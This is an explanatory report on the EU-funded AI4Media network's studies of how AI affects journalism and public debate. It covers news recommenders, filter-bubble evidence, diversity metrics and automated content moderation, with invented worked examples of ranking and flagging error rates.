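# AI4Media's reports on how AI affects media, democracy and public debate

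## What did AI4Media study, and which risks to democracy did it name?

AI4Media was a European research network on artificial intelligence in media, society and democracy. It ran from September 2020 to August 2024 and was funded by Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme at the time. It had 30 partners, including universities, research centres and companies (Bravo and Carola, 2024, *Final report on dissemination and communication activities*). Most of their work was technical. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the official summary of the project, lists more than 430 publications and 110 pieces of software, on subjects such as deepfake detection and video analysis. A much smaller group studied how AI affects journalism, broadcasting and public debate. Its members came mainly from the University of Amsterdam, KU Leuven in Belgium and the Netherlands Institute for Sound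 and Vision, the Dutch broadcasting archive.

### The reports and their methods

The group began with a literature review, *Initial white paper on the social, economic, and political impact of media* (Schjøtt Hansen, Helberger and colleagues, February 2022). It defined AI by its function, as the full or partial automation of tasks or decisions that would previously have needed the intelligence of a media professional. It used "media" to mean news organisations, media archives and public service media, which are broadcasters with a legal duty to serve the whole public, usually with public funding. It covered social media platforms only as distributors of news.

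Experts in the network found literature by snowballing. They picked papers that seemed good starting points, followed the bibliographies to further papers, and treated any text that kept reappearing as a new starting point. They included a text if it dealt explicitly with AI, connected AI to a media practice such as production or archiving, and offered some insight into the effects on the industry or on its role in society. Where a topic seemed to have too little coverage, they ran extra searches. They describe the review as selective, and most of its cases come from the United States and Europe.

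A review of this kind can show which harms scholars worry about and how they expect those harms to come about, but not how often they occur. Snowballing also follows citations, so it tends to find a field's established work and miss work outside it. Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits and harms of AI described in the literature "remain to large degrees speculative".

A technology roadmap followed in March 2022. AI4Media (2023) described it as an overview of the AI tools available to the media industry, with their opportunities and challenges. An accompanying survey received 150 responses from AI researchers and media professionals. AI4Media's *Pilot Policy Recommendations for the use of AI in the Media Sector* (2022), delivered that September, drew on those responses and on the network's own legal, technical and social research. The content moderation report, a legal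 and policy study of how platforms remove or demote what people post, came out in March 2023.

*Final white paper on the social, economic, and political impact of media* (Schjøtt Hansen, Krack and colleagues, December 2023) draws on six workshops. Three of them included people from the industry and covered topics on which the literature offered little guidance. In April 2022, six European media organisations met online to discuss recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees. Another online workshop covered content moderation, which means deciding which posts or comments to remove, hide, demote or promote. Both were invitation-only and lasted two hours. For the workshop on audiovisual archives, 12 people from the Balkans and the Mediterranean met in Zagreb for a day and a half in March 2023. The organisers chose those regions because earlier research had mostly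 overlooked them.

The policy workshops took place in Zurich, Pisa and Amsterdam between June and November 2023. Participants reacted to provocative statements about AI and the media, then each wrote down three wishes for regulation and ranked them in groups. The Zurich participants were media professionals and researchers at a journalism conference. The Pisa participants were AI4Media partners, and the Amsterdam participants were legal and media scholars from a laboratory at the university that led both white papers.

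Small meetings like these are good for finding obstacles that nobody has yet written about, but they are a poor guide to how common those obstacles are, since six organisations cannot represent Europe's news media. At the policy workshops, agreement with the network's draft recommendations is weaker evidence when it comes from people inside the network, or from its leading university, than when it comes from outsiders. The participants make, study or distribute media, so the workshops offer no direct evidence of how AI affects readers or voters.

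The last of the societal reports, the final policy recommendations, was due in August 2024. Three researchers from Leuven and Amsterdam presented the recommendations at a policy event in Brussels that June. AI4Media (2024) reported in July that the recommendations combined support for the media, such as sustainable funding schemes, with safeguards, such as access to the APIs of large platforms (interfaces that let outsiders retrieve a platform's data). The stated aim was to protect the media's independence, plurality and role as watchdogs. Partners also wrote papers for practitioners. The Netherlands Institute for Sound & Vision's *The media sector on its AI journey* draws on a June 2024 consultation by the institute and the Flemish public broadcaster VRT with representatives of 16 media and technology organisations.

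### Six societal concerns

The initial white paper names six concerns about AI in the media. Most involve an ordinary use of AI, meant to save time or reach an audience, that indirectly damages something democratic debate needs.

The first risk is bias and discrimination. Many media organisations lack suitable training data and use their own articles or past decisions on reader comments, so the software reproduces the habits of the people who made those choices. General-purpose datasets can also be skewed. Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues cite an IBM study that found more male than female faces in six of eight widely used open datasets. One predicted effect is that if the resulting coverage or moderation keeps favouring some groups, others may feel unrepresented and turn away from public debate. AI can also counter existing bias. AI4Media's *New white paper maps the societal potentials and challenges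 of AI* (2022) suggests it might help correct the overrepresentation of male sources in the news.

The concern about media independence and commercialisation starts from a conflict, much older than AI, between the editorial and business sides of a news organisation. News now reaches much of its audience through intermediaries such as Google and Facebook, whose ranking software affects how many people see a story. Editors learn from audience data which stories reach the most people. An editor who follows those numbers will commission more sensational items and fewer on politics, and the review cites research that links less political news to lower political participation. Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues also allow for the opposite outcome, since a newsroom that understands its audience better might seem less elitist and draw more people in.

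European media also depend on Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon for most of the data and technical infrastructure they need for AI, and these companies build their products chiefly for commerce. Jim Duran, director of the Vanderbilt Television News Archive in the United States, complained that ready-made tools suit archives badly, since archives describe objects rather than sell them. His staff had to reshape their data to suit the algorithm. Other archives feared losing control of their intellectual property, because suppliers' terms of service left unclear what would happen to collections used for training. Within media organisations, the technical and commercial staff who understand the systems gain influence, and editors may be overruled on technical grounds.

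The white paper also discusses Google's funding of European newsrooms. It relies on a 2020 study by Alexander Fanta and Ingo Dachwitz of the company's Digital News Innovation Fund, which paid for many experiments there. They did not find that Google directly influenced the organisations it paid, but some recipients reportedly censored themselves, and Google used the fund as a bargaining chip when the EU was negotiating stricter rules. A successor programme gave far less to projects that media organisations ran independently and focused more on Google's own products. In a footnote, Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues disclose that several AI4Media partners had themselves received such funding. The risk to democracy is that newspapers will hesitate to investigate a company that funds them, and so fail to hold it to account. This is among the better documented steps in the argument, but the evidence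 concerns one company's programme, and self-censorship is difficult to measure.

Unequal access to AI threatens media pluralism, the availability of many independent sources and viewpoints and the public's exposure to them. Local and regional outlets have less money for AI than large media groups. If AI lowers the large groups' costs, the small ones fall further behind, and some close or sell. Reginald Chua of Thomson Reuters told a researcher, "You can't compete if you don't automate." Automated coverage of small events and sports might also revive local news, provided local outlets can afford the tools. Access also differs by language. Most tools work best in English, and speakers of minority languages may get poorer moderation and have a weaker place in online debate.

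On labour displacement and professional control, the white paper reports only a few cases of AI leading to layoffs in the media. It puts more emphasis on who exercises judgement. Managers come to value technical skills more than editorial ones, and performance data increasingly influences hiring and retention. Most organisations say they keep a "human in the loop", a person who supervises the system. But at the scale of automated news production, that person may be unable to check what the system does or act on what they find.

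The fifth concern covers privacy, transparency, accountability and liability. To personalise the news, a publisher has to track what people read. Readers who know this may become wary of unpopular or sensitive subjects, and the white paper uses the legal scholar Neil Richards's term "intellectual privacy" for the freedom they would lose. Readers who do not know that software selected or wrote an item cannot object to it. If a publisher, an outside supplier and an in-house developer all contributed to an automated article that defames someone, it may be unclear which of them that person can sue.

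The last risk is manipulation and disinformation. Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues call this an "institutional threat" and focus mainly on the harm to institutions, though they also consider individuals, including their freedom to form opinions. The manipulation comes from outsiders, who use deepfakes (images or recordings altered to show people saying things they never said) or bots (automated accounts that can make a small group look large). On this reading, a false story can do harm even when few people believe it. As such material spreads, people also begin to doubt outlets that published none of it, and the media lose some of the legitimacy they need as a common source of facts.

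The evidence for the decisive step in that chain is thin. The white paper cites a 2020 survey by Georg Rehm in which media organisations regarded misinformation as very damaging to trust in their sector. The survey shows what they feared, but not that disinformation caused a measured fall in trust. The white paper also cites Cambridge Analytica, a company that used targeted advertising to try to influence votes in the United States and Britain, but the attempt does not prove that the advertising changed how people voted.

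Countermeasures can hurt institutions too. Automated removal sometimes catches legitimate speech, and the people affected often get no satisfactory explanation and no way to complain. Schjøtt Hansen's earlier research with a colleague suggested that removing Covid-19 sceptics' posts pushed some of them further into conspiracy theories. Fact-checking organisations have become institutions themselves, and many partner with Facebook, so their public standing depends partly on a platform whose systems outsiders cannot inspect. That dependence has since become more visible with Meta's plan to replace fact-checkers on its US platforms with notes written by users, which is the subject of an item in AI4Media's *Societal Impact* listing.

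### From concerns to policy needs

After the workshops, Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues named six policy needs in the final white paper. They chose needs based on their impact on the media industry and on how often and how strongly participants had raised them. The table pairs these needs with the earlier concerns by subject; the white paper did not match them one by one.

| Concern (2022) | Related policy needs (2023) | Example of a measure |
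|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Research access; responsible development | Open, ethically made datasets |
| Media independence and commercialisation | Power imbalances | Funding and AI infrastructure independent of big technology companies |
| Unequal access | AI divides | Shared regional projects; datasets for smaller languages |
| Labour and professional control | Transparency; responsible development; global and societal policies | Training for staff; attention to displaced workers |
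| Privacy, transparency and liability | Transparency | Disclosure of AI use to audiences; more openness from suppliers |
| Manipulation and disinformation | Research access; global and societal policies | Access to platform data for researchers; attention to polarisation |

The concerns about independence and unequal access reappear almost unchanged as policy needs. Readers' privacy and legal liability have no policy need of their own, and the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, is treated partly as an obstacle because it makes datasets harder to share. Disinformation has no separate need either, although the concern about it includes perhaps the broadest claim about democracy. The most likely reason is the choice of participants, since organisations that want to build or buy AI will tend to ask for money, data and bargaining power.

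EU law was changing while AI4Media did this work. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms, including on moderation and recommender systems. The European Media Freedom Act (EMFA), adopted in 2024, protects media independence and pluralism. The AI Act, also adopted in 2024, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. The DSA and the AI Act were still proposals when the initial white paper came out, so it called for regulation to fill some gaps that legislators were already trying to close. By the Brussels event of June 2024, regulators and media organisations mainly wanted enforcement, with time to apply the new laws before any more arrived. AI4Media reported that participants still thought the laws did little about the imbalance of power between big technology companies and the media, or about long-term funding.

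### The AI Media Observatory

OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months after the initial white paper, and newsrooms quickly began using generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues cite this as proof that any report on the subject describes only the moment in which it was written. Their remedy was the AI Media Observatory, a website that the network tested from spring 2023 and launched in full that October. By the end of the project, Bravo and Carola counted 113 articles in its feed, 43 videos and 26 profiles in its directory of experts.

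Many of the items on the Observatory are other people's work. Partners wrote some, but an entry can also be just a short heading and a link to an outside study, and AI4Media's *Your AI Media Feed* has a label for "External content". Anyone may suggest an item, and an editor then checks that it concerns the impact of AI on the media sector and fits the site's editorial principles. This check does not repeat the research, so a listing adds little to the strength of a study's findings.

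AI4Media's website stayed online after the grant ended. AI4Media names five organisations that support it financially, including the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision and the company Imagga. When the project ended, the plan was to keep the website online for another five years, until 2029. Editors were still adding material in 2025, including the item on Meta's fact-checkers. It is uncertain whether they have added anything in 2026.

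## Can news recommenders widen what people read?

### How a recommender learns from clicks

Most news recommenders learn from clicks, which readers produce in large numbers without any extra effort. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, describe how this works at Aftenposten, Norway's largest newspaper:

1. The system collects the clicks that subscribers made on the front page over the past 21 days, leaving out articles with fewer than 100 clicks. The result is a very large grid with a row for each reader and a column for each article. Most of its cells are empty.
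2. A technique called matrix factorisation gives every reader and every article a short list of numbers. In the textbook version, training adjusts these numbers to minimise the sum of (r − p·q)² over the grid, where r is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, p is the reader's list and q is the article's. The product p·q ends up high where people clicked.
3. The same product then predicts a reader's interest in articles that he or she has not opened. Readers with similar histories get similar numbers, so each person's clicks affect what the others see. This is called collaborative filtering.
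4. The newspaper combines the prediction with other scores to rank the articles. The personal prediction counts for 20% of the total, popularity for 40%, and recency and past click rate for 20% each.
5. Every three hours the system retrains on the latest clicks.

The last step can create a feedback loop, because people can only click on what they see. If a reader opens several crime stories in one week, crime moves up that reader's page and has more chances to attract clicks, so the next round of training data contains even more clicks on crime stories. Foreign news, further down, gets few clicks, and clicks alone can't show whether the reader dislikes it or never scrolled that far. Ranking by popularity also creates a loop, but it pushes all readers towards the same stories.

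### Personalisation and diversity in the initial white paper

Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues found that publishers personalise news because readers face more articles than they can sort through, streaming services have taught readers to expect recommendations, and publishers want to win back traffic from Google and Facebook. The Swedish regional publisher MittMedia reported that personalisation helped it keep subscribers and gain new ones. Natali Helberger, who co-wrote the white paper, had argued in earlier work that personalisation could also serve democracy, because a publisher could use reading data to find the gaps in someone's news diet and fill them with important stories that the person would normally skip.

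The opposing worry is about echo chambers and filter bubbles, terms that people often use interchangeably. In an echo chamber, people seek out information that agrees with them. In a filter bubble, software selects the information and isolates them among like-minded users. The fear is that either would make society more fragmented and polarised. The white paper was sceptical about filter bubbles. It cited reviews that found no empirical evidence that algorithms produce them, and noted that most people get news from several media and that recommenders were still crude. Other research attributed polarisation to causes such as two-party politics and rising inequality. But the white paper cautioned that the question might need another look once recommenders became more precise.

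Publishers that want diversity have to define it, and their staff may disagree about what it means. Schjøtt Hansen and a colleague studied a large regional news organisation in Denmark while it developed a recommender. Editors found it hard to tell whether the results were good or what to change if they were not, and data scientists often had the final say. The organisation eventually kept some positions on the site under editors' control and added a filter to guarantee a certain amount of local news.

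The white paper treats diversity of coverage, meaning who and what appears in the news at all, as a separate problem. After readers complained of too many "men in suits", the *Financial Times* built JanetBot, a tool that classifies the people pictured on its home page as men, women or undefined. Such tools can be biased. One Microsoft system misjudged the gender of 6.3% of faces overall, but of none of the white men and 20.8% of the dark-skinned women. Coverage also limits recommenders, which can only rank the articles a newsroom has produced.

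In their white paper, Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues concluded that the sector needed best practices and policies for "diversity by design", which means making diversity one of a system's goals from the start. They urged big media companies to go first. Publishers had little guidance on judging a recommender by anything other than commercial success.

### The April 2022 workshop

The six commercial and public service organisations at the recommender workshop discussed this problem. Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues organise the discussion around three questions.

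The first was what a recommender should optimise for. Participants suggested measuring whether people discover content they would not usually find, whether the system serves minority groups, and whether it follows the outlet's editorial mission. They also wanted to measure what it avoids, such as harmful feedback loops. In practice, most of them still tested how accurately systems predicted clicks, especially systems they had bought. Editorial values are hard to quantify, and there were no good benchmarks for comparing different outlets' recommenders.

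Participants also asked how to weigh the expense of recommenders and the risks to readers' privacy. Storing data and training models are expensive even for large organisations. Renting cloud computing can lower the cost, but it makes a publisher dependent on another commercial supplier and may expose readers' data. Suggestions included collecting as little personal data as possible and letting readers opt out. Participants doubted that long technical explanations would help, since these can put readers off without making anything clearer.

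The third question was how much say the audience should have. Publishers could hold focus groups, particularly with marginalised people, though the people most at risk of being overlooked are also the hardest to recruit. Publishers could also let readers adjust their recommendations. But readers tend to prefer what they know and agree with, so a system that follows their wishes may reproduce the feedback loop.

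A large Danish commercial publisher presented the framework it was using to build a recommender in-house, partly to depend less on big technology companies. It has four value domains:

- **Moral responsibility:** ethical values such as transparency, fairness, privacy and avoiding harm.
- **Public service:** journalistic values such as truthfulness, objectivity, pluralism and relevance. The list also includes sensation.
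- **Economic value creation:** cost-effectiveness, strategic independence and better service for attractive groups of customers.
- **Technical excellence:** good performance on the chosen goal, with efficient use of data and computing.

These values can conflict. For example, serving the most profitable customers better may be unfair to everyone else. The framework makes such conflicts explicit, but the publisher still has to decide which value to prioritize. The workshop identified seven points at which such decisions arise.

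| Decision | What the organisation has to settle | Main compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Mission definition | Which values matter, with management, journalists, lawyers and technical staff all involved | Which values are negotiable |
| Buying or building | Whether an outside system can serve those values | Lower cost against control |
| Data collection and cleaning | Whether the data are varied enough and free of harmful bias | Better data against readers' privacy |
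| Model selection, training and testing | Which type of recommender suits the goals | The number of models tested against the budget |
| Testing across locations | How the system performs on the front page and in each section | Engagement in some places, diversity in others |
| Testing beyond accuracy | Whether people see and read more varied content | What matters against what staff can measure |
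| Scaling | How much computing power the live system needs | Performance against running costs |

Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues do not report testing whether publishers that work through these decisions end up with more diverse recommenders. The list is useful in practice because it involves editors before the technical choices are final, which might have helped the editors in the Danish study.

### A worked example of topic diversity

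The following example is invented. A news site has ten slots to fill and covers five topics. List A contains eight crime stories and two sports stories, and the site expects a reader to click on 3.0 of them. List B has two stories on each topic, with 2.6 expected clicks. One common measure of variety is normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K

Here pₖ is the share of the list that topic k takes up, and K is the number of available topics, in this case five. A topic missing from the list adds nothing to the sum. The result runs from 0, when every story is on the same topic, to 1, when all topics have equal shares.

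- List A: −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) / ln 5 = 0.500 / 1.609 ≈ 0.31
- List B: −5 × (0.2 ln 0.2) / ln 5 = 1.0

A recommender that maximises clicks will choose list A. The publisher could change that by adding a bonus for diversity and maximising clicks + w × H. List A then scores 3.0 + 0.31w and list B scores 2.6 + w, so the recommender will choose B if w is greater than about 0.58. Click data can't show what w should be, because w expresses how many clicks the publisher is willing to give up for variety.

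The score also depends on the choice of K. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, divides by the logarithm of the number of topics that appear in the list. By that formula, list A would score 0.72, and a list with five crime and five sports stories would score a perfect 1.0 despite omitting three topics. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same denominator.

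Neither version measures viewpoints. The ten stories in list B would still score 1.0 if they all relied on politicians from the same party, and ten articles about a single tax reform would score 0 even if each took a different political position. Researchers often measure topics because newsrooms already label their articles by section, whereas someone would have to judge each article's viewpoint.

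### Evidence on filter bubbles

Researchers still disagree about filter bubbles. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) says the idea has "held up well empirically". It cites older research in which collaborative filtering reduced the diversity of content over time, and a Facebook study that attributed ideological sameness to both the algorithm and users' own choices. Its disagreement with the initial white paper is partly about definitions. A recommender can somewhat narrow someone's reading without cutting them off from other views, and neither effect necessarily changes their political opinions.

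#### News sites and apps

In the largest recent test on a newspaper's own site, personalisation slightly increased the variety of articles people saw and clicked on. From 30 November 2023 to 2 January 2024, Aftenposten randomly assigned about 58,000 subscribers to either its usual ranking or the version with 20% personalisation. Holzleitner and colleagues used the Gini index to measure how unevenly views were spread across sections. The index is 0 when all sections get equal shares and approaches 1 when a few get nearly everything. It fell from 0.650 to 0.615 for the articles people saw, and from 0.552 to 0.542 for those they clicked on. Readers clicked on 60% of the articles they saw, up from 52%, mainly because they scrolled past fewer of them.

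However, these figures describe each group as a whole. If half the readers saw only sport and the other half only culture, the group would look balanced even though each reader saw only one topic. The baseline was also a ranking based heavily on popularity, which already concentrates attention on a few stories. Editors chose the pool of articles and placed the top four by hand, so the result may not apply to systems with less supervision. Three of the six authors work for Schibsted, which owns the newspaper.

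Although the personalised version had a more even spread, the politics section fell from ninth most shown in the ordinary version to outside the top ten, while football entered the top ten. The debate section rose from eighth to sixth, and political stories may also appear in other sections. Still, an editor who cares about informed voters would want to know about these changes in ranking, which the Gini index does not measure.

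Offering variety does not guarantee that people read it. Park analysed 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks from a mobile news app between January and June 2026. The biggest category made up 37% of recommendations but 69% of clicks. Much of this gap comes from the small number of clicks per user, because someone who clicks three times can cover at most three categories. Park therefore compared each user's clicks with a random sample of the same size from their recommendations. The gap in entropy, a measure of variety, shrank to 0.032 among people with at least five clicks and was close to zero among those with at least ten.

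Clicks were still somewhat more concentrated than recommendations by another measure, the sum of squared category shares. Among the 251 users with the fullest records, the sum was 0.082 higher for clicks, compared with a difference of 0.48 between lists A and B. Changing the recommender in such an app would leave most reading unchanged, because on days with a recommendation list on record, only 11.3% of clicks went to articles on it, and headline sections accounted for about two thirds of all clicks.

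The workshop's idea of giving readers more control has had mixed results. For *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), Liu, Shivaram and colleagues recruited 102 American voters in late 2021 to use a political news recommender. Half could only vote articles up or down. The others could also see which interests and political leanings the system had inferred, and change them with sliders. Both groups steered the system towards less politically diverse news, though they could have widened it. Among people who started with moderately diverse articles, those with sliders narrowed their selection less. The sliders also helped people notice that they were in a bubble, and those who started with extreme articles were more likely to move away from them, but some who started with moderate articles moved towards the extremes. With 51 people in each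 group, the differences between subgroups are uncertain.

Publishers and platforms can also adjust their recommenders themselves. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a 2019 test by Lu and colleagues at a Dutch financial newspaper with about 1,100 readers over ten days. A version that favoured recent articles produced more diverse recommendations with no significant loss of accuracy.

#### Social media and video platforms

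On large platforms it is hard to separate the algorithm's influence from the user's. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024) describes a method in which some bots copied the viewing of real users while others followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes co-author Manoel Ribeiro as saying that a person who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than usual. This suggests that users' preferences account for much of the radical viewing.

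Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested whether changing what people watch also changes their opinions. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a website that resembled YouTube, using videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, one group got a balanced choice of four videos after each one they watched. For the other group, three of the four shared the political slant of the last video. The slanted system changed what people watched but had almost no effect on their attitudes. Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the experiments cannot rule out effects from years of use or on a small number of vulnerable people. Liu, Hu and colleagues also cite a longer experiment on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges increased viewing of balanced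 news but did not detectably change attitudes.

The strongest evidence that a feed can change opinions comes from X. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Those who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The experiment found no effect on party allegiance or on hostility between the parties. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions, possibly because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it. The people who started on each feed had also chosen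 it themselves, so the two groups might have reacted differently for other reasons.

Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts that Democrats saw in the algorithmic feed, compared with 5.4% in the chronological one, so this was not a typical filter bubble. The larger change was in posts from news organisations, which fell from about 27% of the chronological feed to 11% of the algorithmic one, while entertainment and political activists took up more space. For people who rely on such a feed, losing professional news may be a bigger problem than losing opposing opinions. The finding applies only to X in 2023, and the company can change its algorithm at any time.

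Together, these studies support the initial white paper's doubts about sealed bubbles, but not the conclusion that recommenders are harmless. They suggest that a recommender can widen what people see if its owner makes that a goal. The effect on what people read is smaller, and none of the studies followed individual newspaper readers long enough to show whether the effect lasts.

### Policy requests and the Digital Services Act

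The workshop participants asked for policy support in three areas. They wanted more knowledge and bargaining power when dealing with suppliers, so that a publisher without its own developers could ask for a system that optimises for something other than clicks. They wanted benchmarks that compare media organisations and cover more than accuracy. They also wanted joint projects with universities, on technology and values, to share the cost.

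The DSA addresses a different problem, the power of platforms over their users. Under Article 27, online platforms other than small businesses must use plain language in their terms and conditions to explain the main criteria their recommenders use and why some count more than others. They must also describe any options users have for changing those criteria. If users can choose between rankings, the control must be easy to reach from where the ranking appears.

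Under Article 38, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. They must assess each year whether their services, including their recommenders, endanger civic debate or media pluralism, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find.

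In practice, a user of a very large platform should be able to find out roughly why a post appears and switch to a feed without profiling, such as a chronological one. In the experiment on X, turning the algorithm off brought more posts from news organisations into people's feeds but did not reverse any shift in opinion. Perhaps few people use this option, since 76% of participants were on the default algorithmic feed before the experiment.

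The DSA does not require a recommender to offer diverse topics or viewpoints. Its recommender rules apply to services that distribute their users' material, so they generally do not cover a newspaper that ranks only its own articles. A small publisher that buys a click-based system therefore gets little help from the DSA in negotiating for a different one.

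## What does automated moderation do to public debate?

A platform has to decide whether to keep a post before a recommender can rank it. People post far more than any staff could read, so large platforms leave much of this work to software. *Report on Policy for Content Moderation* (Krack, Dutkiewicz and Yildirim, 2023) cites Facebook's figures for the third quarter of 2021, when the company acted on 22.3 million pieces of hate speech and 9.2 million of bullying and harassment. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), content moderation includes removing or demoting a post, stopping its author from earning money from it, and suspending the author's account.

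### Matching and prediction

Matching finds copies of known material. A company converts a banned image or video into a hash, a string of data that identifies it, and stores the hash in a database. When someone uploads a file, the software computes its hash and looks for a match. Google, Facebook, Twitter and Microsoft led the creation of a shared database of terrorist material, so that each could block what another had already identified.

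Matching can't detect new material. On 15 March 2019, a gunman who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast the attack live on Facebook. No database contained the footage. The live video ran for 17 minutes, and people had viewed it about 4,000 times by the time Facebook removed it. Others then uploaded copies, many of them altered, and a filter or a change of speed can be enough to prevent a match. Within 24 hours Facebook had blocked 1.2 million copies at upload, about 80% of those it found, and deleted another 300,000 that had got through. Krack and colleagues treat this as a failure of matching, which is fair for the live broadcast and the altered copies that got through, but not for the copies blocked at upload.

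Prediction is meant for new material. Developers train a classifier on posts that people have labelled, for example as hate speech or not. It learns which features, such as blood, nudity or certain words, tend to go with each label, and then scores new posts. The platform chooses a threshold and either sends posts that score above it to a human moderator or removes them automatically. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also more harmless posts.

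A post's features alone are often not enough to determine whether it is acceptable. Krack and colleagues illustrate this with the "napalm girl" photograph of 1972, which shows a naked child running from an attack in the Vietnam War. Facebook removed it under its rules on child nudity, saying that it was difficult to allow one such picture and not others, but later reinstated it. Krack and colleagues do not say that software made the decision, and a human moderator who followed the rule literally could have made the same mistake.

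YouTube and other platforms repeatedly removed material posted by the Syrian Archive, a non-profit organisation that documents war crimes, as extremist. Whether a video is propaganda or evidence can depend on whether an armed group or an archive posts it. Removing the archive's videos may deprive prosecutors at the International Criminal Court of evidence.

Classifiers also need examples in the right language. India was Facebook's largest market, with more than 400 million users, but the company had no hate speech classifier for Hindi until 2018 or for Bengali until 2020. More than 600 million people in India speak one of these languages. Even within a language, a classifier may not work on a new subject. Krack and colleagues note that one trained to spot Holocaust denial will not detect denial of the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar.

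### How a small error rate becomes a large number of mistakes

A false positive is an acceptable post that the software flags, and a false negative is an abusive post that it misses. In this invented example, a news site receives 100,000 comments, of which 2% are abusive. One column shows the results of the site's filter for a widely spoken language, and the other shows what a weaker filter for a small language would do with the same number of comments.

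| | Large language | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments the filter catches | 90% | 70% |
| Acceptable comments it wrongly flags | 5% | 10% |
| Correct flags | 1,800 | 1,400 |
| Wrong flags | 4,900 | 9,800 |
| Abusive comments missed | 200 | 600 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 27% | 12.5% |

Most flags are wrong even with the better filter, because there are 49 acceptable comments for every abusive one. If *p* is the share of comments that are abusive, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *w* the share of acceptable comments that it wrongly flags, then:

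Share of flags that are correct = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

Half of the better filter's flags would be correct if it wrongly flagged about 1.8% of acceptable comments instead of 5%. If abuse were rarer, that rate would have to be even lower.

The consequences depend on what the site does with flagged comments. If it deletes them automatically, speakers of the small language lose twice as many harmless comments as speakers of the large one and still see three times as much abuse. If people spend 30 seconds checking each flag, they need about 56 hours for the large language and 93 hours for the small one, where they also find less abuse. Raising the threshold for flagging would reduce wrong flags but let more abuse through.

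### The argument from freedom of expression

Krack and colleagues start from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects even ideas that offend, shock or disturb. A state may restrict expression only if the law provides for it, the aim is legitimate, and the restriction is necessary in a democratic society. These conditions bind states rather than companies. Under EU law, a platform can become liable for illegal material that it knows about and leaves up, but it has usually risked little by removing legal material. A cautious company will therefore remove doubtful posts, so the state indirectly restricts speech without a court deciding whether the posts were illegal.

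In a 2012 copyright case, the EU's Court of Justice warned that a filtering system might fail to distinguish lawful from unlawful communications and so block lawful ones. In 2020 the French Constitutional Council struck down rules that gave platforms 24 hours to remove hateful material that users had flagged, and one hour for terrorist or child abuse material that the authorities had reported. It found that short deadlines and high fines encouraged platforms to remove whatever anyone flagged.

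Leaving abuse up can also restrict speech, since people who expect abuse may stop taking part. It is hard to say whether stricter moderation leaves a debate more or less free, because that depends on who stops posting in each case, and platforms can count deleted posts but not the posts people decided not to write. Krack and colleagues acknowledge that the medium- and long-term effects of moderation on media, society and democracy are not yet known.

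### What practitioners reported in 2023

*AI4Media Results in Brief*, by Schjøtt Hansen, Krack and colleagues, describes the participants in the February 2023 workshop as nine industry actors, though one was a university researcher who also advised the United Nations. The others included an Austrian newspaper, a German broadcaster, an American owner of at least one very large platform, and several companies that build moderation tools. Many participants therefore had a commercial interest in better data and wider use of their products. Some came from AI4Media's own partners.

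Participants considered software essential at this scale, partly to protect moderators. It can filter out the most violent material immediately and put the worst of the rest at the front of the queue. The content moderation report cites an estimate of about 100,000 moderators and research linking the work to burnout and post-traumatic stress. Participants still wanted people to handle complaints and review borderline cases, especially humour and satire. This is difficult in live comment sections, where decisions must be made within seconds and the computing costs more.

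Software can also identify constructive comments. A newspaper could move them to the top of a discussion, which rewards the people who write them without deleting anything. Participants also suggested using classifiers to count attacks on politicians and other public figures, because little evidence existed on the scale of the problem.

Their biggest difficulty was getting data. One participant was building a moderation tool for Facebook and could collect posts through the platform's API, but not those Facebook had already removed, which would have been the most useful examples. The General Data Protection Regulation came up again as an obstacle to sharing datasets, but Krack and colleagues also report a view from the same discussions that companies often use it as an excuse to withhold data on removed posts.

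The labels were also a problem. Definitions of hate speech differ between countries and change with events such as wars. Schjøtt Hansen and colleagues add in the final white paper that moderators make inconsistent decisions because they get tired and have been trained differently. A classifier trained on those decisions learns the inconsistencies.

### The moderation gap

Participants used "moderation gap" to mean the difference in quality between automated moderation in English and in other languages. They said it causes under-moderation because software trained mostly on English misses abuse in other languages. They said it also causes over-moderation because platforms apply Western, often American, ideas of what counts as hate speech to places where people use and understand words differently.

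Better software would reduce only some of this harm. A weak classifier makes both kinds of mistake, as in the invented example, and more local data should help with both. But if the platform's policy misjudges local speech, a perfect classifier will remove acceptable posts more consistently. Correcting the policy requires giving local people a say in the rules. Participants complained that large platforms were unwilling to work with outside companies that develop local tools.

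One proposal was transfer learning, which means training a model on one language and adapting it to a similar one. Two participants had tried this and reported high accuracy after retraining with only 10 to 20% labelled data. If this is confirmed, neighbouring language communities could share a regional model and each label a small dataset.

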